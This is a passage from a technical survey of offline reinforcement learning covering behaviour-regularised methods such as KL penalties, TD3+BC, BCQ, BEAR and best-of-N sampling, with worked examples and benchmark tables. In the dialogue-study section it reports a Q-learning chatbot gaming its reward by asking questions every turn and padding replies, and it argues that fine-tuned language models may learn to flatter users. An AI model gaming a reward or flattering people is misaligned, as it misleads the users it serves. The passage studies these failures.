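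Their method often did better than LSTD-Tournament on the hopping robot. On a broader benchmark, the differences between the methods were small relative to the overall error. Better selection has limited benefit when all the candidates are inaccurate. More accurate visit ratios also did not consistently improve the value estimates.

### How well current methods rank candidates

Choosing a policy requires only that the estimates rank the candidates correctly. The table shows how well several offline measures did this, as reported in the robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026). A positive correlation means that policies with better scores performed better.

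| Candidates | Offline measure | Correlation with actual performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 robot models | SoftOPC | 0.94 (ranks) | *Physical AI* |
| The same 15 models | Temporal-difference error | 0.48 (ranks) | *Physical AI* |
| 6 robot checkpoints | Error in predicted actions | 0.31 | *Physical AI* |
| Discount policies, log from an A/B test | Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.04 | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* |
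| Discount policies, log from the existing policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.33 | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* |
| 21 checkpoints for inserting a part | Five measures of jerky motion | 0.70 to 0.80 | *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* |

SoftOPC scores a Q-function by how much higher its values are for actions from successful episodes than for actions in general. Its result is impressive, but the 15 models had success rates ranging from 17 to 91 per cent, and models that far apart are relatively easy to rank. Checkpoints from a single training run are usually closer together.

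The discount results show the effect of poor coverage. The A/B test randomised actions, so every action had support, but the best policy spent 75 per cent of its time in states that rarely appeared in the log. Fitted Q-evaluation undervalued that policy by 0.23, although the true values of all the candidates spanned only 0.34. Importance sampling did no better, with an effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 500 records. Both methods improved when the log came from several different past policies. A log of human behaviour might likewise give better estimates if it includes people whose different habits lead them into different states.

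Of the 67 measures, only the five for jerky motion passed the reliability tests, and they worked for only one family of policies on one task. None of the 67 could compare different types of policy or predict how often the robot would pick up the part. They probably missed pick-up rates because grasps fail at the moment of contact, and replaying recorded observations does not reproduce what happens when the robot's own fingers touch the object.

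## Penalising divergence from the behaviour policy

An algorithm can use the estimated behaviour policy during training, by charging the learned policy for departing from it. The usual objective subtracts a multiple α of the KL divergence from the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − α · KL(π ‖ μ̂))]

KL(π ‖ μ̂) compares the two policies' action probabilities in the state at step t, and E averages over the trajectories that π produces. With α = 0 the objective is ordinary return maximisation, and as α grows the best policy comes closer to copying the people in the log. *CoDrift* (Ni, Mei and Xu, 2026) still gives value minus a weighted penalty as the common form of these methods.

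### The one-step solution

With a single decision the objective becomes

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q̂(a) − α Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/μ̂(a)]

A short argument gives its maximum. Define a new policy by multiplying each of the people's probabilities by an exponential of the estimated value, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

π*(a) = μ̂(a) · exp(Q̂(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σₐ μ̂(a) · exp(Q̂(a)/α)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q̂(a) = α log[π*(a)/μ̂(a)] + α log Z. Substituting this for Q̂(a) in the objective leaves

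J(π) = α log Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

An action with μ̂(a) = 0 keeps probability zero, however high its estimated value. For every other action, the penalty only partly protects against overestimation. If an estimate is too high by e, the action's weight is too large by a factor of exp(e/α). In the log of 1,000 decisions, C's estimate is 0.40 too high, which multiplies its weight by 55 when α = 0.1 and by nearly 3,000 when α = 0.05.

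The table applies the formula to that log, taking the observed frequencies as μ̂. The last column is the effective sample size.

| α | A | B | C | Estimated value | True value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copying) | 0.900 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.511 | 0.509 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.834 | 0.145 | 0.021 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 925 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.205 | 0.080 | 0.544 | 0.513 | 438 |
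| 0.05 | 0.249 | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.687 | 0.464 | 16 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 5 |

With α = 0.1 the policy does slightly better than the people. With α = 0.05 it puts more than half its probability on C, and its estimated value rises while its true value falls. No α gives a true value above about 0.513, although always choosing B would give 0.60. B never becomes the most likely action because, as α decreases, C overtakes A at about 0.058 and B overtakes A only at 0.044.

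The failure at α = 0.05 comes from C's lucky record. If C had succeeded in two of its five trials, the same α would have given a true value of 0.544, better than any result in the table. The right α therefore depends on the size of the errors in Q̂, which cannot be determined from the log.

In longer problems the solution has the same form in every state, with Q̂ now including future penalties. The value of a state becomes

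V(s) = α log Σₐ μ̂(a|s) · exp(Q̂(s, a)/α)

which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target. If the bandit's state came up later in a longer task, ordinary Q-learning would pass back a value of 0.80. This soft maximum passes back 0.523 with α = 0.1, so much less of C's error reaches earlier states.

### Two directions of divergence

KL(π ‖ μ̂) averages over the learned policy's actions, so it is large when π favours actions people rarely took. The reverse, KL(μ̂ ‖ π), averages over people's actions, as the maximum-likelihood loss does, so it increases little when π puts probability on a new action but still gives the old ones some.

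Solving the one-step problem with the reversed penalty gives π(a) = α · μ̂(a)/(λ − Q̂(a)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 0.1, the policy for the bandit log is about (0.30, 0.05, 0.65), with a true value of 0.44. A larger α raises the true value, but to at most 0.510. With this penalty, the policy can also put probability on an action that nobody ever took, if that action has the highest estimated value.

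The two directions of the KL divergence also rank policies differently when the data mix several habits. In the earlier example, operators steer left or right around an obstacle, half each way. If the learned policy must be a Gaussian as narrow as one habit, and μ is the true mixture, KL(π ‖ μ) is log 2, or about 0.7, for always steering left and more than 40 for steering into the obstacle. KL(μ ‖ π) is about 99 for steering left and only about 49 for steering into the obstacle, because the middle has a smaller mean squared distance from the recorded actions.

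This seems to favour KL(π ‖ μ̂), but that direction requires a good model of the people's action probabilities. The opposite direction requires only the logged actions, because it equals the behaviour cloning loss plus a constant.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how severely a poor μ̂ can distort the penalty. They fitted Gaussian policies to demonstrations by maximum likelihood, using neural networks that output a mean and a variance for each state. Away from the demonstrated states, the variance should have been large, but it fell almost to zero. When π and μ̂ are both Gaussian, the divergence between them includes the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance of μ̂. If π has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.2 away from that of μ̂, the penalty is 2 when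 the standard deviation of μ̂ is also 0.1, and 247 when it is 0.01. The penalty's gradients grow in the same way and can outweigh the Q-function's contribution.

A minimum variance would stop the explosion, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards a mean that is unreliable in those states. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the data, and learning became stable and much faster. They trained online, so their agents reached states that the demonstrations did not cover. An offline algorithm computes the penalty only in logged states, so the problem should be less severe, though an overconfident network can still give tiny probabilities to reasonable actions in states it has seen once.

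### Penalising the policy or the value target

An actor-critic method can apply the penalty in two places. In the policy update, the actor maximises Q(s, a) minus α times the divergence in the current state. In the critic's target, the penalty for the next state lowers the value that bootstrapping passes back:

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π(·|s′), μ̂(·|s′))]

The divergence D can be KL or another measure. A penalty in the policy update alone discourages the actor from departing from the behaviour policy in the current state, but doesn't account for departures in later states. Adding the penalty to the critic's target lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states where the actor would diverge from the behaviour policy.

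Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC to compare such choices. For each of four simulated robots, they used five logs of a million transitions, generated by a partly trained policy with a different kind of noise for each log. For every variant, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, ran the resulting policies, and kept the settings with the best average performance over the five logs.

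Using a penalty mattered far more than which form it took. Four ways of measuring divergence, including two that need no model of the behaviour policy, gave similar results. Penalising both the target and the policy usually worked slightly better than penalising the policy alone, but was slightly more sensitive to the settings. An ordinary off-policy algorithm worked on only one of the four robots, and behaviour cloning never beat the partly trained program.

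That conclusion may not extend to human logs. Wu and colleagues suspect that their logs varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state, and they expect the choice of divergence to matter more in other settings. Their logs probably lacked cases like the obstacle example, which has two habits in one state.

The penalty in the target can also cause problems because it accumulates over steps. In the bandit log with α = 0.1, the policy's penalty is about 0.021 per decision. The same penalty at every step of a long task with γ = 0.99 would lower the policy's values by about 2.1, twice the highest return available in the drinks-can task. *FOCAL* (2020), a method for learning several related tasks offline, reports an extreme case on a simulated four-legged robot. The penalty in the target usually needed an extremely large weight before training converged, and the Q-values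 became very large negative numbers. Penalising only the policy kept the Q-values close to the real returns.

*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the Q-values can diverge even when the policy update includes a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. To prevent this, it adds a second penalty, on steep gradients, to the critic's training.

### The squared-error penalty of TD3+BC

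TD3+BC avoids modelling the people's policy altogether. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3 and changed the actor's objective to

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = α / (average of |Q|)

where a is the logged action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance similar when one task's rewards are a hundred times larger than another's. Here α multiplies the value instead of the penalty, so a larger α means a weaker penalty, the reverse of its meaning in the KL objective. The default is 2.5. Apart from rescaling the state features, this was the only change to TD3.

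The squared error is the cloning loss for a Gaussian of fixed width, so it corresponds to KL(μ ‖ π) and is lowest at the average of two habits. At the obstacle, steering fully to one side adds 1 to the average penalty compared with going straight. With α = 2.5, the policy avoids the obstacle only if the critic's estimate for the side route exceeds its estimate for the collision by more than 0.4 times the average Q-value.

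On 15 benchmark logs from simulated robots, TD3+BC had a total score of 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning, 764 for CQL and 975 for a much more complicated method. Training took 39 minutes, while CQL took four hours. Results were almost the same for α between 2 and 3 but began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4. Fujimoto and Gu also found that, with every offline method they tested, including their own, a trained policy with a good average could do very badly in single episodes, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped.

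Those logs came from programs. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results on human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand. Its method, ReBRAC, adds a separately weighted squared-error penalty to the critic's target as well, and uses deeper networks. A score of 100 is expert performance.

| Task, human demonstrations | Cloning | TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
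|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 34.4 | 81.8 | 103.5 |
| Opening a door | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hammering a nail | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moving a ball | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The gain on the pen task is large, but no method in the table, including cloning, works on the other three tasks. A penalty can keep a policy close to the recorded actions, but this helps little if policies close to those actions fail. Tarasov and colleagues also chose the settings for TD3+BC and ReBRAC by running policies in the simulator, so someone with only a log should expect worse results.

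### Why one α does not fit every state

Human behaviour is often consistent in some situations and varied in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers. Nearly all of them stop at a red light, but when joining a motorway, some merge smoothly and many hesitate or merge dangerously. A good policy should copy the drivers at the light but depart from most of them when merging.

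A small calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose 1 per cent of drivers in the log ran the light and happened to get away with it, so the estimated value of running it is 0.5 higher than that of stopping. At the junction, 10 per cent merged well, and merging well is worth 0.2 more than what the others did. The one-step formula gives these probabilities:

| α | Runs the red light | Merges well |
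|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.091 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When α is small enough for the policy to merge well half the time, the policy runs the red light 71 per cent of the time. An α large enough to prevent this leaves the merging almost as bad as the average driver's. KL penalises running the light more than merging well because it is the rarer action, but the error in its estimated value is large enough to outweigh the difference.

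Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this. They measure how unevenly a policy departs from the log across states, giving extra weight to states the log rarely covers. When the departures are very uneven, only a large α can guarantee that the policy will not be much worse than the people, but a large α also limits how much better it can be. Even the best possible α does not avoid this trade-off.

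One experiment demonstrated the problem in a maze. The logged behaviour was consistent in the narrow corridors and nearly random in the wide rooms. Two standard methods copied the random movements in the rooms and never reached the goal. With weaker constraints, the same methods hit the walls in the corridors.

The proposed remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of all logged actions, including bad ones that people often took. ReDS trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the log but have low estimated values, and lowers those values too. The learned policy can then avoid bad actions that are common in the log, while actions outside the log still have low estimated values. ReDS succeeded 80 per cent of the time in the maze.

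On larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, ReDS scored 73 and 53 on two logs in which the amount of variation differed by region, compared with 55 and 42 for CQL. On two logs with regional biases, it scored 74 and 45, compared with 73 and 50 for CQL. The evidence is promising but limited, because Singh and colleagues used three training runs per result and chose the best checkpoint by running the policies. They also measured how much the divergence between a fixed policy and the log varied from state to state. The standard deviation of this divergence was 18 and 9 on their own logs but 2 on the standard ones, so a method with a single α may look better on common benchmarks than it would on records of human drivers.

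### Setting α without running the policy

Picking the α with the highest estimated value does not work. In the bandit example the estimate rises steadily as α falls, so this method leads back to the greedy policy. Wu and colleagues also found that learned Q-values were a poor guide to performance, even when they stayed within a reasonable range. The effective sample size gives a better warning in the example, falling from 438 records at α = 0.1 to 16 at α = 0.05, but it does not show which α is best.

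Some methods adjust the weight, α, during training. An early one, BEAR, raises α when the divergence exceeds a threshold and lowers it otherwise. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with the recommended threshold, the divergence almost always stayed above it, so α kept growing. A fixed α did slightly better, but they had tuned it by running policies, and an adaptive weight is attractive mainly because it avoids such tuning.

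*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods tuned for each log do much worse when one setting is used for all of them. Its algorithm, ASPC, learns the α of TD3+BC. It takes a trial step with the current α and scores the resulting policy on its estimated value and its closeness to the logged actions, with a penalty for abrupt changes in either. It then adjusts α in the direction that would have improved the score. With one configuration for 39 logs, ASPC performed 35 per cent better than the baseline on average.

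TD3+BC uses the same policy to choose the robot's actions and to supply the actions in the critic's targets. In *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Choi and Hong (2026) use a separate policy for each purpose, each with its own learned α. They adjust the acting policy's α to increase estimated value, discounting gains where the critic's slope changes sharply, and adjust the other α to keep the targets stable. Their method averaged 83.0 on 15 logs, compared with 77.6 for ASPC and 61.2 for TD3+BC. On three of the four logs for which they plot the weights, the acting policy ended up with the weaker penalty. This fits the way errors spread, since overrated actions distort other estimates only when they are used in the targets.

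Both algorithms still score a trial step with the critic whose errors the penalty is meant to limit. At any one time, they also use a single learned weight for all states, so neither solves the problem of the red light and the junction.

The best weight also depends on what the log contains. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot collects its own data by moving at random, and TD3+BC then trains it to drive to a place shown in a photograph. The squared error has a weight of 0.001, whereas the default setting of TD3+BC would amount to a weight of 0.2 if Q-values averaged 0.5. Random movement covers many actions and is not worth copying, so a weak penalty makes sense. Logs of skilled people cover a narrow range of actions that are well worth copying, so using the same weight there would be reckless.

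### A dialogue study

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tested the KL penalty with real people. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website for people to chat with and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They treated the conversation so far as the state and the next word, from a vocabulary of 20,000, as the action.

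Nobody had scored the replies, so the researchers computed rewards from the text afterwards. Most of these rewards measured the user's reaction, such as positive sentiment, longer messages, longer conversations and typed laughter. Another rewarded replies close in meaning to the user's message. The last rewarded the model for asking questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

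The penalty's reference policy was a language model already trained on other conversations, and its weights also initialised the Q-network. In the notation used here, α was 2. One version used ordinary Q-learning with the penalty added to the reward, and another used the soft maximum. A third version replaced the reference with a weighted average of several dialogue models.

After offline training, the new models were deployed on the website. Ninety paid raters chatted with them for at least three turns at a time and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The total score is the sum of the five scales and ranges from 5 to 35.

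| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain batch Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| The same, with pessimistic targets | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty, soft maximum | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL penalty, soft maximum, averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

The totals have margins of error of ±1.6 to ±2.0, so the three versions with a penalty are indistinguishable. Together, they were significantly better than the methods without a penalty. Another method, which sampled words from the reference and kept the one with the highest Q-value, had the lowest total, 10.58.

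Plain Q-learning exploited the reward function by asking a question every turn and filling each reply to the 30-word limit, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The models with a divergence penalty kept to plausible language and became more polite and cheerful, which drew better reactions from users.

However, even the best total averages less than 3 points out of 7 per scale. The trained models drew better reactions than the pre-trained reference model but did not beat it on quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, which captured only part of what makes a good conversation. The study provides strong evidence that the penalty prevents the damage done by unrestrained Q-learning, but none that offline RL produced better conversations than the pre-trained model.

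Applying this to human actions needs some care, because programs chose all the logged actions and people only reacted to them. A policy trained on human actions should exploit a poorly designed reward just as much. If a company trained a policy on its support staff's replies and rewarded positive sentiment, it could expect the policy to flatter customers, even though people wrote the original replies. Staying close to a competent reference policy should also still help, if one exists.

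The study provides much less evidence about penalties that rely on an estimated human policy. Its reference was a model with known word probabilities, trained on far more text than the log contained. For doctors or robot operators, μ̂ usually has to be estimated from the log itself, which brings problems of mixed habits, missing information and overconfidence. The main reference also wasn't the policy that produced the log, which came from many different models. The penalty kept the policy close to sensible language in general, which is easier than keeping it close to what particular people did.

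Fine-tuning language models on human preferences commonly uses the same objective, with the model before fine-tuning as μ̂ and a learned model of people's judgements as the reward. Training usually samples new replies, so it is not fully offline, but the reward model can still overrate unfamiliar text much as a Q-function overrates unsupported actions. The penalty for gibberish is large because the original model gives it almost no probability. The penalty is much less effective against fluent replies that the reward model wrongly prefers. If one reply in a hundred from the original model is flattering, a policy that always flatters, and otherwise writes as before, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, for the whole reply, which is 0.023 per word for a 200-word reply.

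## Restricting the policy to actions the log supports

On the log of 1,000 decisions, a KL penalty weak enough for the policy to favour B was also weak enough for it to favour C. An alternative is to rule out actions that people rarely or never took and let the policy choose freely among the rest.

### Support and density

The support of the behaviour policy μ in a state is the set of actions it sometimes takes there. Kumar and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the learned policy may not take any action whose probability under μ is below a cutoff ε. It can divide its probability among the other actions in any way. A density constraint, such as a limit on KL divergence, also keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to μ's.

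The difference between matching people's action frequencies and only staying within the support of the log matters most when people often chose poorly. Suppose they spread their choices evenly over ten actions, only one of which is good. A policy that has to match their frequencies takes the good action about a tenth of the time, while a policy that only has to stay within the support can take it every time. If people already choose the best action 95 per cent of the time, the two constraints lead to almost the same policy.

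Kumar and colleagues bound the loss from learning under such a restriction. For a set Π of permitted policies, the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ + L(Π)/(1 − γ)

δ is the error that each round of fitting adds, averaged over the log. C(Π) is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and L(Π) is the most that the restriction can cost in a single step. Raising ε shrinks C(Π) but can increase L(Π). In the bandit log, a cutoff of 0.05 removes C and costs nothing, because B remains. A cutoff of 0.2 also removes B and costs 0.1.

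The bound gives little practical reassurance for long tasks. The paper's limit on C(Π) contains a factor of 1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ)f), where f is the share of the log that falls in the least visited state the permitted policies can reach. If those policies can reach 1,000 states, f is at most 0.001, so the factor is at least 89,000 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

Their small grid-world experiment is better evidence for a moderate restriction than the bound is. Estimating only the behaviour policy's values limited the spread of errors from the part of the grid with little data, but that policy mostly led to the wrong corner. Restricting the maximum to supported actions confined the errors to that part and still gave nearly optimal values elsewhere.

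### BCQ

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) is the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed after showing how ordinary algorithms fail on Hopper. It never computes the probability of an action. Instead, it draws candidates from a model of the logged behaviour and lets the critics choose among them. Each round of training has six steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on a batch of logged states and actions, so that it learns to produce actions like those in the log.
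2. In each next state s′, draw n candidate actions from it.
3. Adjust the candidates with a perturbation network, which can change each component of an action by at most Φ.
4. Score every candidate with two critics, as λ times the lower estimate plus 1 − λ times the higher one, and keep the highest score.
5. Train both critics towards r + γ times that score.
6. Train the perturbation network to make adjustments that raise the first critic's estimate.

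The deployed policy also draws n candidates, adjusts them and takes the one with the highest value under the first critic. The perturbation lets it reach slightly better actions without drawing a huge number of candidates. BCQ is behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow without limit.

BCQ gives most of the weight, λ, to the lower of the critics' two estimates, which penalises candidate actions whose estimates differ. For example, with λ = 0.8, a candidate with estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.50, while one with estimates of 0.65 and 0.60 scores 0.61, so BCQ chooses the second. With λ = 1, the score is the lower estimate, as in TD3.

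In every test on simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the policy that supplied the data. One log contained 100,000 transitions from an expert program that took random actions 30 per cent of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than this program, while cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. Cloning did best on expert data without the random actions or noise.

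### A guarantee for deterministic problems

Fujimoto and colleagues also analyse a simpler algorithm, which stores values in a table and takes the maximum in the Q-learning target only over actions that the log contains in s′. They prove that it learns the best policy among those that take only actions logged in each state, and that from any logged state this policy does at least as well as the people did.

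The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, and each action must always have the same result in a given state. The log must also be coherent, meaning that it includes an action taken from every next state it records, unless the task ends there. Complete recordings satisfy this condition. The remaining conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning, which are a suitably shrinking learning rate and repeated sampling of every transition.

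In a deterministic problem, a single recording of an action shows its full effect. The policy can therefore combine parts of different recordings, provided that they pass through a common state. For example, it can take a quick grasp of the can from an operator who then fumbles at the bin, and a clean placement from another who grasped the can clumsily.

The bandit log violates the determinism condition. C appears in it five times, so the rule permits C, and the algorithm picks it because four of those five trials happened to succeed. When states are continuous, almost no state occurs twice, so the only permitted action is usually the one the operator took, and the policy can do little more than repeat the logged actions. The neural version of BCQ generalises between similar states but has no such guarantee.

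### A threshold for discrete actions

With a short list of actions, a model can give the probability of each one, and sampling is unnecessary. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a discrete BCQ that permits an action only if

μ̂(a|s) / max over b of μ̂(b|s) > τ

and then takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value, both in the training targets and in deployment. The cutoff is relative so that it can never reject everything. If doctors spread their choices evenly over 25 dose combinations, each has a probability of only 0.04, but its relative probability is 1.

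In the log of 1,000 decisions, the relative frequencies are 1 for A, 0.106 for B and 0.0056 for C.

| τ | Permitted actions | Choice | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | A, B | B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | C | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With τ = 0.3, the policy does slightly worse than the people, who succeeded about 51 per cent of the time because they sometimes chose B. Any τ between 0.0056 and 0.105 gives the right answer, but one cannot determine this range from the log. A threshold of 0.1 is also close to the upper limit. People choose B with probability 0.10, so a log of this size would contain 100 such choices on average. In about one such log in six, they would by chance choose B 90 times or fewer, and a threshold of 0.1 would then exclude it.

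The Atari experiments used τ = 0.3 on ten million transitions per game from one partly trained program. Discrete BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the program's performance when the program's random actions were removed. The paper calls this closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning.

The threshold probably explains much of this result. Overall, about 16 per cent of the program's actions were random. Even with only three actions, each of the others would have had about 6 per cent of the most likely action's probability. With τ = 0.3, an accurate μ̂ therefore excludes all but the most likely action, so the Q-function doesn't affect the choice. The same would happen with a log from consistent professionals, but more actions would pass the threshold if the people in the log disagreed.

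### BEAR and maximum mean discrepancy

Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR to allow larger departures from mediocre data. It trains an actor to maximise the critics' values while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the actor's actions and the logged behaviour below a threshold, which they set at 0.05. MMD needs only samples. If x and x′ stand for actions from the behaviour, and y and y′ for actions from the actor,

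MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 · mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

The kernel k is a similarity score, near 1 for actions close together and near 0 for actions far apart. The MMD is small when the actor's actions are about as similar to people's actions as people's actions are to each other.

With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it compares their densities as well as their supports. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples, MMD behaves roughly as if the behaviour policy were uniform over its support. In their robot experiments, computing MMD from four samples worked slightly better than computing it from ten.

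The bandit log shows how rough this can be. BEAR is meant for continuous actions, but it can be applied here by setting k to 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then 0.02 for always choosing A, 1.63 for always choosing B and 1.81 for always choosing C. Using fewer samples raises all three figures by the same amount on average. A limit strict enough to exclude C would therefore let the policy choose B only rarely.

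On a million transitions from a half-trained program, BEAR did much better than BCQ, whose results were often close to those of cloning. BCQ also failed on data from a random policy. These results are compatible with its success on the noisy expert's data. Good actions are still common in that data, so the likely actions BCQ considers include them, but in a half-trained program's log the better actions may be rare.

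Kumar and colleagues got worse results on the half-trained data when they replaced MMD with a KL constraint, even after tuning the constraint by hand. The later BRAC comparison found little difference between several divergences, including MMD, so the advantage of MMD is doubtful. Kumar and colleagues also report that performance sometimes declined in long training runs, and they leave open how to match supports reliably when actions have many dimensions.

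### The best of N samples

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the perturbation network from BCQ. Their method draws N actions from μ̂ and takes the one with the highest Q-value, and its training target uses the same rule:

r + γ · E[max of Q(s′, a′) over N samples a′ from μ̂]

With N = 1, this estimates the value of the people's own policy. As N grows, it approaches Q-learning restricted to the support of μ̂. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, increasing N never makes the policy worse.

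With estimated values, a larger N can hurt. In the bandit log, the policy chooses C whenever at least one sample is C, and otherwise chooses B if one of the samples is B. Using the observed frequencies as μ̂ gives these results:

| N | A | B | C | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.511 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.385 | 0.025 | 0.546 | 0.536 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.783 | 0.095 | 0.607 | 0.569 |
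| 100 | 0.000 | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.679 | 0.521 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.799 | 0.401 |

The best true value, about 0.569, is well above the 0.513 achievable with the KL penalty. Sampling can raise an action's probability at most N-fold, however large its estimated value. Under the KL penalty, C's weight grows exponentially with its overestimate, whereas sampling uses only the ranking of the estimates. The policy also stays fairly close to the people's, since its KL divergence from μ̂ is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 2.0 for N = 20.

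The estimated value keeps rising with N, so it cannot be used to choose N. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that small changes to the behaviour policy were enough for good performance on their benchmarks, which suggests starting with a small N.

### Errors in the behaviour model

Apart from BCQ's small adjustments, BCQ and best-of-N sampling evaluate only actions that μ̂ proposes, so their protection depends on how accurately μ̂ models the logged behaviour. Suppose 1 per cent of the draws from μ̂ produce an action that nobody took, and the critic overrates it enough to rank it first. The policy then takes that action whenever it is among the N candidates, which has a probability of 10 per cent with N = 10 and 63 per cent with N = 100. The inflated value also enters the training targets, so extrapolation error returns.

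If the model of the operators' behaviour is crude, its samples will almost certainly include actions the log doesn't support. In the obstacle example, half the operators steer to about −1 and half to about +1. A single Gaussian fitted to their actions puts 38 per cent of its samples between −0.5 and 0.5, where no operator steered, so ten samples include at least one such action 99 per cent of the time. The critic has no data on these actions, but the policy takes one whenever the critic rates it highest of the ten.

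Like many other continuous models, a Gaussian gives every action some probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) points out that as N grows, the candidates cover nearly the whole action space and the target becomes the ordinary Q-learning target. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore treat a small N as a safeguard against errors in μ̂. They also replaced the usual autoencoder with an autoregressive model, because actions decoded from an autoencoder's simple prior often match the data poorly.

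A model can also omit actions that people did take. If a sampler never proposes steering left, the policy cannot steer left, however good that option is.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow models can represent several distinct habits without assigning high probability to the actions between them, so they suit these methods as samplers. They are harder to train to maximise value directly, because the critic's gradient has to pass back through every denoising or flow step, which is slow and often unstable.

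Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this by training two policies. A flow model f(s, z) only clones the log, turning noise z into an action over several steps. A second network turns the same noise into an action a_z in one step, and training minimises

−Q(s, a_z) + α · ‖a_z − f(s, z)‖²

Each noise value has its own target, the action that the flow model produces from it. At the obstacle, the penalty trains the second network to steer left for noise values that the flow model maps to the left and right for those it maps to the right. Following both habits therefore incurs no penalty, whereas the squared-error penalty of TD3+BC is lowest for steering straight ahead.

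But this penalty does not restrict the policy to actions the log supports. Park and colleagues show that it is an upper bound on a squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far actions must move to turn one distribution into the other. If steering left is better, switching entirely to it moves half the actions by 2, for an average penalty of 2α. Sending every action into the obstacle moves each by only 1, for a penalty of α. Best-of-N sampling with N = 5 would include a left turn 97 per cent of the time and incur no penalty for choosing it.

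Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, compared best-of-N sampling from a flow model with Flow Q-Learning on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. After offline training, best-of-N succeeded 51 per cent of the time and Flow Q-Learning 37 per cent. The gap was largest on tasks with two cubes, where the rates were 68 and 29 per cent. However, best-of-N is slower to run. With 20 candidates and ten flow steps, it evaluates the flow network 200 times per decision, while Flow Q-Learning evaluates its second network once.

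Li and colleagues also sampled sequences of five actions and scored each sequence as a whole. This suits data from human operators, whose next command depends on the previous one. It raised the average only to 52 per cent offline, but helped much more once the robots could practise.

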